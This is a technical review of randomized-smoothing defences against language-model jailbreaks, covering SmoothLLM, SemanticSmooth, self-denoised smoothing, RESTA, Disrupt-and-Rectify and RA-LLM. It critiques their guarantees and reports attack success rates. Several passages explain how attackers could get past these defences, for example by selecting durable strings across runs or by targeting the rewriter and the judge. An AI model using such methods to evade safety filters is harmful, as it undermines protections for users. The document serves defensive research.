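The formula in the preprint contains a mistake. It gives the first factor of the hypergeometric term as the number of ways to choose i items from M, and a lemma in the appendix derives the same wrong factor. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character string and 24 altered positions, the printed "probabilities" add up to about 0.00006 instead of 1, which would mean the defence almost never works. The preprint's charts show high success probabilities, so they presumably come from the correct formula, which Kumarappan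 and Mehrotra print.

The proof also has a smaller gap. The definition of k-instability covers a damaged string after an intact request, but SmoothLLM damages the request too, and the proof assumes that k-instability still holds. This extra assumption probably matters little, since a garbled request should be harder to answer harmfully.

The larger difficulty is knowing k. Robey and colleagues plot the guarantee for k at 2, 5 and 8 but don't show that any actual string has one of these thresholds. They call k-instability a simplifying assumption and use it to help choose N and q, which is reasonable. Robey keeps it in the dissertation version. But an operator who receives a prompt doesn't know whether it contains an adversarial string, how long the string is or how many changes would disable it, and so can't tell whether the guarantee covers the prompt. By contrast, Cohen's radius can be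 calculated for each picture from the classifier's outputs.

### Attack strings weaken gradually

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether real strings have a threshold. They prepared GCG and PAIR attacks for 500 harmful requests, aimed at the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured the success rate as they changed more and more characters. They found no sudden drop to zero. The rate fell steeply at first and then levelled off, and an exponential curve described it well. For swaps in GCG strings on Llama 2, the fitted curve after i changes is

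$$\mathrm{ASR}(i)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i}+0.013$$

That gives about 21 per cent after one change and 4.4 per cent after six, and the curve never falls below 1.3 per cent.

Their explanation is that a string depends on a few critical characters. If each change has the same chance p of hitting one, the chance that i changes all miss is (1−p)^i, which decays exponentially as i grows. But the fitted rate implies a p of about 0.31, which would make nearly a third of the characters critical, not just a few. A wrong character also affects the tokens around it, which may be why so many characters matter.

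The floor at 1.3 per cent is harder to interpret, because it could come from strings that survive almost any perturbation or from answers that the judge wrongly marks as jailbreaks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that the floor depends on how the judge handles each model's output. They found a higher floor and generally slower decay for PAIR, as one would expect of an attack written in ordinary language.

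They therefore replace the threshold with a weaker condition. A string is (k, ε)-unstable if a copy with at least k changed characters in the string still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε:

$$\Pr\big[\text{jailbreak}\mid X\ge k\big]\le\varepsilon$$

The chance that one copy is harmless is then at least

$$\alpha\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,m_S)}\Pr[X=i]$$

and the vote works as before. The bound gives the defence no credit for copies with fewer than k changes, though many of those would fail too. With ε at zero, it reduces to the original guarantee.

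Kumarappan and Mehrotra illustrate it with an organisation that wants SmoothLLM to stop at least 95 per cent of GCG attacks on Llama 2, and so accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve first falls below 5 per cent at six changes, so k is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and SmoothLLM alters 10 per cent of the prompt, or 24 characters. On average, ten of these fall in the attack string. The chance that at least six do is 0.978, so one copy is harmless with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.929.

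One copy therefore falls short of the target. Two copies give 99.5 per cent, because both would have to jailbreak the model for the attack to succeed. Three give 98.6 per cent, because two harmful copies are now enough for a majority. Ten give 99.998 per cent. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten as "typically sufficient", which is true, but two already meet the target under their bound. They also derive a tighter bound that uses the fitted curve to include the protection from copies with fewer than six changes. Under that bound, a single copy gives 94.97 per cent.

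The value of ε may be too low, which would make the recommendation look less wasteful. The fitted curve, extended back to zero changes, gives a success rate of only about 30 per cent. Either one changed character is enough to stop most strings, or the pool includes many strings that never worked. If the pool does include many such strings, those that did work would survive six changes about 14 per cent of the time, not 4.4. Three copies would then stop about 93 per cent of them, and ten about 99.8.

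### From the average string to a particular one

The definition of (k, ε)-instability applies to one string, but the curve that gives ε pools results from many strings. Very different sets of strings can produce the same pooled value.

If 5 per cent of the copies with six or more changes still succeed across a hundred attack strings, the benefit of making more copies depends on how those successes are spread among the strings. If every string has the same 5 per cent chance on each such copy, the binomial sum applies to each string, and ten copies stop practically every attack. If instead 95 of the strings never survive six or more changes and the other five survive any number, SmoothLLM stops the 95 almost every time but never stops the other five, however many copies it makes. With one copy, the average rate of protection is 92.9 per cent in both cases. With more copies, it approaches 100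 per cent in the first case but can never exceed 95 per cent in the second.

Voting removes random variation between copies of the same prompt, but not differences between prompts. Attack strings probably differ in how often they still work after being damaged, because the search that produces them stops at different points and some requests are easier to get answered than others. Measuring these differences would require damaging each string many times and recording its success rate separately. The published curves do not give these per-string rates.

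An attacker can make the problem worse by sending many strings and keeping the ones that get through. Those strings are the most durable, so the pooled ε no longer describes what the operator faces. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker can't see the random changes or adjust the string during a single run of SmoothLLM, but that doesn't rule out selection across runs. A new attack method would also have its own curve. Kumarappan and Mehrotra accept that operators would need to refit the curve for each combination of model and attack, so the guarantee can only cover attacks that somebody has already measured. An image certificate covers any attack within its radius, including new ones.

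### When the bound is empty

If k is larger than the number of characters SmoothLLM alters, the bound is only α ≥ 0. In the worked example, SmoothLLM alters 24 characters, so if k were 25, no copy could have enough changes in the string and the sum would have no terms. The proposition formally excludes this case by requiring k ≤ M. The defence might still work against such a string, but this bound is no reason to expect it to.

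This can happen at ordinary settings. Suppose k stays at 6 and q falls from 10 to 2 per cent, which degrades answers to harmless prompts much less. SmoothLLM then alters only four of the 240 characters, fewer than k, so there is no guarantee. At 5 per cent it alters 12, and on average five of them fall in the string. The chance of six or more is 0.377, so the bound for one copy is 0.36, and the vote over ten copies lowers it to 0.27.

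The tighter bound is much better at 5 per cent, at about 0.93 for one copy. But more than half of that figure comes from the fitted curve for copies with fewer than six changes, so it is closer to a forecast from past measurements than to a guarantee. The strict version needs something like the 10 per cent setting, at which Hase and colleagues found that SmoothLLM roughly halved Vicuna's scores on ordinary tasks.

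The formula fits semantic attacks poorly because they have no separate adversarial string. The whole text of a PAIR prompt is the attack, so every altered character falls inside it. The hypergeometric term therefore drops out, leaving α ≥ 1−ε whenever SmoothLLM alters at least k characters. The bound then depends on ε, the probability that the attack survives those alterations. If a persuasive prompt survives more than half the time, the bound for one copy is below one half, and extra copies weaken the guarantee further.

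### Hiding tokens instead of changing characters

Two papers seek broader guarantees for language models. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) aims to analyse smoothing defences in general. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, return to the logic of the image certificates and try to derive a radius from the model's votes, without assuming how fragile the attack is.

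Their theorem follows an earlier result for pictures. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, considered attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. Their defence hides most of the picture at random, classifies what remains, and repeats this many times to take a vote. If a copy happens to hide every pixel the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original. For a picture of n pixels, with h kept and r changed by the attacker, the chance of this is

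$$\rho=\frac{C(n-r,\,h)}{C(n,\,h)}$$

In the worst case, the attacker flips the vote on every copy that contains a changed pixel, so the winner's share, p_A, can fall by at most 1−ρ. The classification is safe if p_A − (1−ρ) is still above one half. Levine and Feizi tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and kept only 45 pixels per copy. If an attacker changes eight pixels, about 62 per cent of copies contain none of them, so a winner with more than 88 per cent of the votes is safe. They could certify more than half of the test images against any change to eight pixels, with a classifier that was right about 97 per cent of the time even though each copy kept only about a twentieth of the pixels.

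Cheng and colleagues do the same with tokens. They divide a prompt into a fixed part, which holds the system's instructions and the chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's), and a variable part, which holds the user's text. In each copy of the prompt, the defence keeps the fixed part and hides a random share of the user's tokens. It hides them by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. The model classifies each copy as one to refuse or comply with, and the defence follows the majority.

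Ordinary models cope badly with text that has missing tokens, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model on prompts with randomly hidden tokens. This method, which they call noise-augmented alignment tuning, teaches the model to recognise a harmful request from fragments. It can strengthen the guarantee because the radius grows with the size of the majority in the vote.

The theorem as printed is wrong. Under it, the decision is safe if the winner's lead over the runner-up, p_A − p_B, is greater than 1−2ρ. The proof beneath it ends with a different threshold, 2(1−ρ), or 2−2ρ, mislabelled as the condition in the theorem. The proof's threshold is correct and matches Levine and Feizi's.

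With the lost 1 restored, the condition requires ρ to be greater than one half, because a lead can't exceed 1. If the defence keeps 70 per cent of the user's tokens, as Cheng and colleagues prefer, a single changed token appears in 70 per cent of the copies. Unless we assume something about the model, that token could flip all of those copies and change the vote. The correct certified radius is therefore zero whenever the defence keeps half or more of the tokens.

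The table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radii each condition could give, which would require all 100,000 sampled copies to agree. The last column shows the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Limit, condition as printed | Limit, condition as proved | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
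| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 | 34.2 |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 | 56.1 |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 | 65.8 |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 | 67.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 0 | 68.3 |

At 50 and 70 per cent, the reported radii exceed even what the faulty condition allows. Elsewhere, Cheng and colleagues report an average radius of 14.6 tokens at 70 per cent, about twice the limit, so the misprint can't be the only error. They also list a certified radius of 4.2 tokens for SmoothLLM, although its certificate does not produce a radius. Under the correct condition, even a six-token radius requires hiding nine tenths of the user's text, and the model then scores not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

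The measured attack success rates do not depend on the theorem. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GCG succeeded 84.2 per cent of the time without a defence and 1.2 per cent when the defence kept 70 per cent of the tokens. The success rates of two other automated attacks also fell, from 68.9 to 0.8 per cent for TAP and from 72.1 to 1.5 per cent for AutoDAN. In the same comparison, SmoothLLM let through 3.5 per cent of the GCG attacks. It also lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.5 to 74.3 per cent, while the new defence lowered it to 94.1.

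These results are good, but another group needs to replicate them. The accuracy figures are supposedly MMLU scores, yet the table above gives an MMLU score of 67.9 for the same setting. Cheng and colleagues misread their own results in several places in the discussion, at one point giving SmoothLLM's response time as its certified radius. They do not test the fine-tuned model without the random hiding, so the fine-tuning alone may account for much of the improvement. They also do not describe adapting any attack to the defence. The reported response time of about two seconds can hardly include the 100,000 runs behind each certificate, so a live service would presumably vote over far fewer runs.

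Even a correct theorem of this kind would fit jailbreaks poorly. The proof covers an attacker who replaces tokens without changing the prompt's length, but GCG adds a string to the request. *RS-Del* (2023) handles changes in length for sequence classifiers. It deletes items at random and certifies decisions within a given edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the method by varying the deletion rate with the input. It also explains that deletion suits the task because sequences within a given edit distance can differ in length, so the random changes must be able to alter length too.

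However, long adversarial strings are still hard to certify against with deletion. Without assumptions about the model, any surviving piece of the string might flip the result for a copy, so the whole string has to be deleted from more than half of the copies. If each token is deleted independently, doing this for a twenty-token string means deleting more than 96 per cent of the prompt, which would leave little of the request for the model to refuse.

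A large radius around a short request would be undesirable anyway. Any harmful question of seven words can be turned into "How do I prune a rose bush?" by substituting at most seven words. A guarantee that the model would refuse the harmful question after any seven substitutions would therefore require it to refuse the question about roses too.

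## Smoothing by paraphrase, reconstruction and embedding noise

Random character swaps can spoil an ordinary question and still leave a persuasive attack intact. A harmless request might read "List three ways to prune an old climbing rose without using the word 'cut'." It has 75 characters, so at a rate of 10 per cent SmoothLLM swaps seven of them. One copy might read "Lis; three wayR to pruKe an old cli4bing rose wit#out using tXe word 'cQt'." Most of these words can be guessed from their neighbours, but the banned word might be "cat", "cot" or "cut". A role-play attack seldom depends on a single word, because it builds its setting over many sentences, and a model can misread several words and still adopt the role.

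Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, measured both effects on Vicuna-13B. They ran SmoothLLM with ten copies on stored attacks for 50 AdvBench requests, and separately counted replies in which the model apologised for not understanding the question. With 5 per cent of characters swapped, 4 per cent of the GCG prompts drew this reply. With 30 per cent swapped, 76 per cent did, and the other 24 per cent drew a real refusal. By the usual measure, SmoothLLM stopped every GCG attack at the 30 per cent setting, but mostly by making the prompts unreadable. At the same setting, 22 per cent of the PAIR prompts drew neither this reply nor a refusal, so they presumably still worked.

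Changing whole words weakens fluent attacks such as PAIR more than changing characters does, but it is less effective against GCG. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues compared the two methods using 10 per cent noise and ten copies of each prompt. Character changes cut GCG's success rate from 95 per cent to between 3 and 10, but PAIR's only from 98 to between 72 and 78. Inserting, deleting or substituting words left GCG at 17 to 26 per cent and PAIR at 50 to 60.

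### Rewriting the prompt

SemanticSmooth keeps SmoothLLM's copies and vote but replaces the typing errors with fluent rewrites. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes seven kinds of rewrite, all done by the protected model itself. The model can be instructed to correct the prompt's spelling, put its verbs into the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate it into French, summarise it, paraphrase it, or lay it out with headings and bullet points. Because the model samples its words at random, the same instruction can give different copies.

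SemanticSmooth makes ten copies, and GPT-3.5 judges whether each answer complies or refuses. As in SmoothLLM, the user gets an answer to one of the copies, so the answer won't reflect any details lost in that copy. Spelling correction would not change the rose request. A summary might shorten it to "List ways to prune a climbing rose", without the number, the age of the plant or the banned word. A French translation would keep the number and the age but ban "couper" instead of "cut", so the model's English answer might use "cut".

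The rewrites that stop the most attacks also reduce instruction following the most. On Vicuna, using only summaries cut the success rate of stored PAIR prompts from 93.7 to 26.7 per cent, but it also cut the share of instructions the model followed on a standard benchmark from 46.8 to 29.1 per cent. With spelling correction, the model still followed 42.9 per cent of instructions, but 56.7 per cent of the PAIR prompts still succeeded.

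Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the policy, to choose rewrites for each prompt. It reads the prompt and gives each of the seven a probability. Training adjusts its parameters θ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacks}}\big[-J(F(T(x')))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[C(F(T(x)))\big]$$

Here T is the rewrite the policy samples and F is the model. J is 1 if the model complies with the attack x′ and −1 if it refuses. C is 1 if the model answers the harmless prompt x correctly and −1 otherwise. The training set had 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 prompts from the instruction-following benchmark, none of which were in the tests.

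Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, show that the policy learned to favour summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling correction and tense changes for harmless prompts. In effect it detects attacks, changing suspicious prompts heavily and the rest very little. This is why it beats a random choice of rewrites on both safety and usefulness. On Vicuna it lets through 22.0 per cent of PAIR prompts instead of 46.7, and the model follows 44.2 per cent of instructions instead of 30.7. It is also a likely weakness, because an attack that the policy misclassified as an ordinary prompt would get only the light rewrites, and each of those, used alone, let through more than half of the PAIR prompts.

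The table gives results for stored attacks on 150 harmful requests. PromptRS is the random-search attack, which combines an optimised string with a template. The attack columns show success rates and the last column shows the share of instructions followed, all in per cent. SmoothLLM uses swaps at 10 per cent.

| Model | Defence | GCG | PAIR | PromptRS | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 97.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 46.8 |
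| Vicuna | SmoothLLM | 2.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 18.7 |
| Vicuna | SemanticSmooth | 4.0 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | None | 91.3 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 44.7 |
| Llama 2 | SmoothLLM | 1.3 | 36.7 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama 2 | SemanticSmooth | 1.3 | 27.3 | 2.0 | 31.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 53.3 | 76.0 | 85.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | SmoothLLM | 1.3 | 33.7 | 10.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | SemanticSmooth | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 59.4 |

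The undefended rates for Llama 2 look far too high. When Ji and colleagues ran PAIR afresh on the same undefended model, it succeeded on 19.3 per cent of requests, compared with 83.3 per cent for the stored prompts. The stored prompts were probably largely ones already known to work. If so, the table shows how many working attacks each defence stops, which is a fair test but a poor guide to the risk to a typical user of the model.

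The PromptRS column is the most encouraging because the policy was not trained on that attack. Llama 2's performance on harmless instructions drops the most, which Ji and colleagues attribute to its weaker understanding of the rewriting instructions. Erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from the end of the prompt and asks the model whether any remainder is harmful, was stricter than SemanticSmooth. It let through only 15.3 per cent of PAIR prompts on Vicuna, but the model then followed only 22.9 per cent of instructions.

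When Ji and colleagues ran PAIR directly against the defended Vicuna, it succeeded on 36.0 per cent of requests, compared with 22.0 per cent for the stored prompts, even though its success rate without the defence was lower in this test (74.7 per cent). Its success rate was 22.0 per cent against the defended GPT-3.5 and 2.7 per cent against the defended Llama 2. These are existing attacks run unchanged against the defended models, so they are not adaptive in Nasr and colleagues' sense. Ji and colleagues left GCG out because the defence supplies no gradients.

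When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, 83 of the results contained a recognisable tactic in plain language, such as demanding a particular output format or assigning a role. Ji and colleagues then showed people one of the model's answers and two paraphrased prompts, and asked which prompt had produced the answer. Participants chose correctly 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. So a paraphrase often preserves part of the meaning that the GCG string had for the model, which may be why paraphrasing alone still let 15.3 per cent of the GCG prompts through on Vicuna.

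### Masking words and filling the gaps

Self-denoised smoothing, from the 2024 study that counted the confused replies, blanks out a random share of the words in each copy of the prompt and has the model fill the blanks so that the sentence reads naturally. The model then answers each completed copy, and the vote is the same as in SmoothLLM.

Blanking 30 per cent of the words removes four of the 14 in the rose request, leaving "List three (blank) to prune an (blank) climbing rose without (blank) the word (blank)." The model might restore it as "List three ways to prune an overgrown climbing rose without using the word 'prune'." The restored sentence is grammatical and keeps most of the meaning, but it loses details that the context can't supply. A fluent repair hides this loss, whereas a typing error leaves visible damage.

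The defended Vicuna refused 92 per cent of stored GCG prompts with 5 per cent of words masked, and 100 per cent with 15 or 30 per cent masked. It gave no baffled replies at any setting, so the repair solves the problem it was designed for. On stored PAIR prompts, the refusal rate rose from 52 to 86 per cent as more words were masked.

Ji and colleagues also ran PAIR against the defended model, with up to 20 attempts per request. At 30 per cent masking, the model refused 68 per cent of requests with the repair and 66 per cent without it, a difference of one request out of 50. The repair helped much more at 5 per cent masking (64 against 40 per cent), but the gap narrowed as masking increased. The repair's main benefit against this attack may therefore be readable prompts rather than extra safety.

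The method's certificates cover text classification, not jailbreaks. Ji and colleagues computed them for two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and sorting news items into four topics. A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same when an attacker replaces up to a given percentage of the words. The argument is the same as for hiding pixels or tokens at random, and filling the blanks doesn't weaken it, because the model works only from the visible words.

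The certified settings also mask far more words than the jailbreak tests, which never masked more than 30 per cent. To certify against changes to 5 per cent of the words, or one word in a sentence of 20, Ji and colleagues found it best to mask 70 per cent of the words in the reviews and 80 per cent in the news items. Above 60 per cent, the method deletes the masked words instead of filling in the blanks, because the model would otherwise be inventing most of the sentence.

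The study tested harmless text only on the two classification tasks, so it is unclear how much the repair worsens a chatbot's answers to harmless prompts. With 5 per cent masking, accuracy on those tasks stayed within one point of the undefended model's. For fluent attacks, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, measured average success rates of 13.3 per cent on six undefended open models, 10.7 per cent with self-denoised smoothing and 16.0 per cent with semantic smoothing.

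### Adding noise to the embeddings

RESTA (Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation) leaves every word in place. Before a model computes anything with a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a long vector of numbers that represents it. Hase and colleagues add the noise there, and only to the user's part of the input, because an attacker cannot change the system's own instructions. The procedure runs as follows:

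1. Look up the embeddings of the prompt and make k copies, each with its own random noise.
2. Let the model choose its most probable next token for every copy.
3. Take the token that most copies chose, and append its clean embedding to all the copies and to the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer has l tokens.
5. Write the rest of the answer from the original, noise-free prompt and the opening that the vote produced.

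In the tests k was 10 and l was 20. Hase and colleagues tried four kinds of noise. Their idea was that the direction of an embedding may hold most of its meaning, so one kind changes only its length:

$$\tilde e = e + z\,\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert},\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

A softer version scales each number in the vector by a separate random amount. Of the other two, one adds noise in every direction and the other adds it only at right angles to the embedding.

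For the rose request, this stretches or shrinks the vector for "cut" in each copy but doesn't turn the word into another one. After 20 tokens, or roughly 15 English words, the model works from the user's exact request again. But an opening that breaks a condition can still spoil the answer, because later text can't remove a "cut" from the first tip.

On Vicuna, length noise at σ = 1.0 made attacks less successful but also made the model worse at following instructions. GCG's success rate fell from 94 to 2 per cent and PAIR's from 84.1 to 30.4. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 61.5 to 50.3 per cent, far less than SmoothLLM's drop to 27.8. But accuracy on the instruction-following benchmark fell from 47 to 27.5 per cent, only slightly better than SmoothLLM's 24. With weaker noise, at σ = 0.4, instruction-following accuracy was 44.4 per cent, but half of the PAIR prompts still succeeded.

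Hase and colleagues picked different noise for different attacks. For random search on Vicuna, the softer kind cut the success rate from 96 to 44 per cent. On Llama 2, a little orthogonal noise cut it from 69 per cent to zero with almost no effect on ordinary use. An operator would have to choose one kind of noise before knowing the attack, so the results for the single setting at σ = 1.0 give a better idea of what to expect.

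They also tested a version that kept the token vote but changed characters instead of embeddings. It let through 44 per cent of GCG prompts and 63.4 per cent of PAIR prompts, which is good evidence that the embedding noise provides much of the protection. *Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extended RESTA to models that read images as well as text. The extended defence roughly halved attack success on a large collection of jailbreaks for such models, and noise aligned with the embeddings again worked best.

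RESTA needs access to the embeddings and control over how the model picks each token. Developers and anyone running an open model have both, but customers who can only send prompts to a closed model have neither. RESTA takes relatively little computation. For a 200-token answer, the model computes 10 × 20 + 180 = 380 next-token choices, compared with 200 without a defence and 2,000 for SmoothLLM with ten copies. It also has to read the prompt 11 times, once per noisy copy and once without noise. RESTA doesn't use a judge, so the user doesn't have to wait for one.

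The saving in computation depends on the tendency Qi and colleagues described, that the first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses. RESTA votes on only the first 20 tokens, and the model then generates the rest from the unaltered attack prompt. If an answer starts innocently and turns harmful after that point, no vote covers the harmful part.

All these tests used stored prompts rather than attacks adapted to the defence. That gap matters more here than for SmoothLLM. Changes in the number of tokens kept Robey and colleagues from averaging GCG's gradients over SmoothLLM's copies. Embedding noise leaves that number unchanged, so an attacker with the weights would not face the same obstacle. Nobody has shown how well RESTA resists such an attacker.

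### Breaking the prompt and then repairing it

Disrupt-and-Rectify smoothing, which Lin, Niu and colleagues published in May 2026, combines SmoothLLM's random perturbation with SemanticSmooth's rewriting. It first randomly disrupts each copy of the prompt, using either one of SmoothLLM's character changes or a word insertion, substitution or deletion. The model then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites, chosen at random or by a trained policy. Finally, the model answers the repaired copies, and a judge sorts the answers into acceptances and refusals.

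If at least half of the answers are refusals, the user gets one of them. Otherwise the model answers the original prompt. One copy of the rose request might lose "old" and come back from the repair with a ban on the word "cat", but that would do no harm unless it led to a refusal. The rule is essentially the one Robey and colleagues seem to have intended for their variant of SmoothLLM, with a simple majority instead of near-unanimity. It shares that variant's drawback, since an attack that passes the vote reaches the model intact and no judge checks the final answer.

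The word "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to the vote. Let α be the probability that one disrupted and repaired copy of a particular attack draws a refusal. The theorem states that N copies produce a refusal with probability at least 1−ε whenever

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\varepsilon}$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent trials can stray from its expected value. Guaranteeing a refusal 95 per cent of the time requires an α of at least 0.89 with ten copies, or 0.62 with 100.

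The bound is fairly loose for the numbers of copies people would use, although Lin and colleagues describe it as tight. With ten copies, the exact binomial sum, which Robey and colleagues had already used, gives the same 95 per cent once α reaches about 0.70. With two copies, which Lin and colleagues recommend for speed, their formula requires an α of 1.37. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee in that setting, whereas the exact sum requires an α of only 0.78.

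The theorem takes α as given, but establishing it is the harder part. Lin and colleagues relate it to the amount of damage q by assuming that α(q) ≥ Lq for some constant L, so that refusals become more likely at least in proportion to the damage. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but that term normally refers to a limit on how fast a function can change, and the proof needs a minimum rate of increase. A given attack need not have such a minimum. Ji and colleagues found that, with character swaps alone, proper refusals on GCG prompts fell from 86 to 24 per cent as the damage rose from 5 to 30 per cent. Repair should reduce that fall, but an operator facing a new prompt still has no value of L to put into the formula.

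Lin and colleagues argue that repair helps because it changes the prompt further, which raises L. However, when they compared the model's representation of each attack in a sample before and after treatment, the successful defences had moved it less than the failed ones. The amount of change is therefore a doubtful measure of protection, and what the repair removes may matter more.

The defence worked well against the attacks tested. With the trained policy, it cut the success rate on Vicuna from 95.2 per cent to zero for stored GCG prompts and from 98 to 20 per cent for PAIR, but only from 80 to 38 per cent for AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. On Qwen2.5, a more recent open model, the rates after defence were 1, 10 and 38 per cent respectively. SemanticSmooth with its own policy reached 2.2, 22 and 44 per cent on Vicuna in the same tests, so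 rewriting seems to provide most of the protection there, and breaking the prompt first adds a little.

When Lin and colleagues ran PAIR against the defended models, it succeeded on 22 per cent of requests to Vicuna, 2 per cent to Llama 2, 12 per cent to Qwen2.5 and 16 per cent to GPT-3.5. These rates are at most four percentage points above those for stored prompts. PAIR was the only attack they ran this way. AutoDAN-Turbo would have been a harder test, since it had done better than PAIR on three of the four models.

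On harmless instructions, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 38.1 per cent to 36.7 with the trained policy and to 30.5 with random rewrites. The larger drop is puzzling. If users receive the answer to their original prompt whenever it is accepted, only wrongful refusals can lower the score, and about one harmless request in five would have to have been refused. Alternatively, the researchers may have scored answers to the rewritten prompts, as they do in a worked example about writing a letter in lower case.

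### What the extra models cost

The table compares the work for one prompt with ten copies. It leaves out the judge's calls.

| Defence | Runs of the protected model | Other models in the tests | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 10 answers | None with the keyword judge | Queries |
| SemanticSmooth | 10 rewrites, 10 answers | Policy network, GPT-3.5 as judge | Queries |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10 repairs, 10 answers | ChatGPT as judge | Queries |
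| RESTA | 10 in parallel for 20 tokens, then 1 | None | Embeddings and token choice |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 10 repairs, 10 answers, 1 more if accepted | Policy network if used; keyword or model judge | Queries |

Rewriting prompts is slow. On one GPU, Ji and colleagues measured 51.4 seconds per GCG prompt for SemanticSmooth on Vicuna, compared with 7.8 for SmoothLLM and 0.7 without a defence. With four GPUs, SemanticSmooth took 3.4 seconds. Four GPUs alone can't make it 15 times faster, so the parallel version must also have handled copies in batches, and the total computation remains large. Lin and colleagues report 7.7 seconds for ten copies and 0.7 for a single run. At that rate, ten answers alone would take about 7 seconds, which leaves little time for ten repairs.

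The helper models also give an attacker more targets. A rewriter has to read the attack, and a prompt that can get a model to produce a harmful answer might also get the rewriter to preserve the harmful framing. Using the protected model as its own rewriter avoids adding a second system, but gives both steps the same weaknesses.

Judges have similar problems. In a check on stored PAIR attacks against Vicuna, Hase and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a newer version of Meta's safety classifier, missed 14 of 69 successful jailbreaks and flagged 9 of 13 failed ones. They also cite an earlier attack that jailbroke closed models and undermined OpenAI's content moderation system. When PAIR runs against a defended model, its prompts pass through the rewriter and the judge, so those runs test both indirectly, but none of the studies optimised an attack specifically against either one.

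## Checking whether refusals return when tokens are dropped

Disrupt-and-Rectify smoothing answers the original prompt unless the model refuses too many altered copies. Three years earlier, Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023) introduced a simpler version, RA-LLM, in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*. It has no rewriting model and detects refusals only by checking for phrases on a list. RA-LLM starts with a model that already refuses most plain harmful requests. A jailbreak adds text that stops the refusal. If that text works only in its exact form, deleting random parts of the prompt should bring the refusal back.

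### Ten tokens from each copy

RA-LLM first lets the model answer the full prompt and looks for a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can not". If it finds one, it rejects the request. If not, it holds the answer back and does the following:

1. Copy the prompt and delete a random share p of its tokens.
2. Let the model write about ten tokens in reply to the copy.
3. Record a refusal if those tokens contain one of the phrases.
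4. Do this for n copies, and reject the request if more than a share t of them drew a refusal.

In symbols, with s_i equal to 1 if the model refuses the i-th copy and 0 otherwise, RA-LLM rejects the request when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i>t$$

Otherwise the user receives the answer to the original prompt. The default settings are 20 copies, with 30 per cent of tokens deleted from each, and a threshold of 0.2. Generating ten tokens is usually enough to detect a refusal because models of that period nearly always refused in their first few words, as Qi and colleagues measured for Llama 2.

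Dropping two tokens might turn "How do I prune a rose bush?" into "How I prune a bush?" in one copy and "do I a rose bush?" in another. The model would probably answer the first and ask what the second means. Neither reply reaches the user, so the missing words can't make the answer worse, as the typing errors SmoothLLM introduces can. The only risk to a harmless prompt is that it will be wrongly rejected. Cao and colleagues give the example of "Do you like apples?", which can shrink to "Do you apples?" and lead the model to apologise that it can't answer.

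### A low threshold instead of a majority

RA-LLM gives refusals more weight than answers, whereas a majority vote weighs them equally. An answer to a copy with tokens dropped is weak evidence that the request is harmless, because the attack may still have worked. A refusal is stronger evidence of harm, because models seldom refuse harmless questions even with words missing. Suppose the model refuses 5 per cent of the copies of a harmless prompt and 30 per cent of the copies of a jailbreak. Exactly five refusals in 20 copies are then about 80 times as likely for the jailbreak, but a majority vote would let it through.

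The table shows the chance of rejection with 20 copies, assuming the model refuses each copy independently with the same probability. It includes the middle column because Cao and colleagues give inconsistent thresholds. Their algorithm requires the share of refusals to be greater than 0.2, which means at least five, but they write in their appendix on cost that four are enough.

| Chance of refusing one copy | Rejected at 5 refusals | Rejected at 4 refusals | Rejected at 10 refusals (half) |
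|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 37% | 59% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 76% | 89% | 5% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | 59% |

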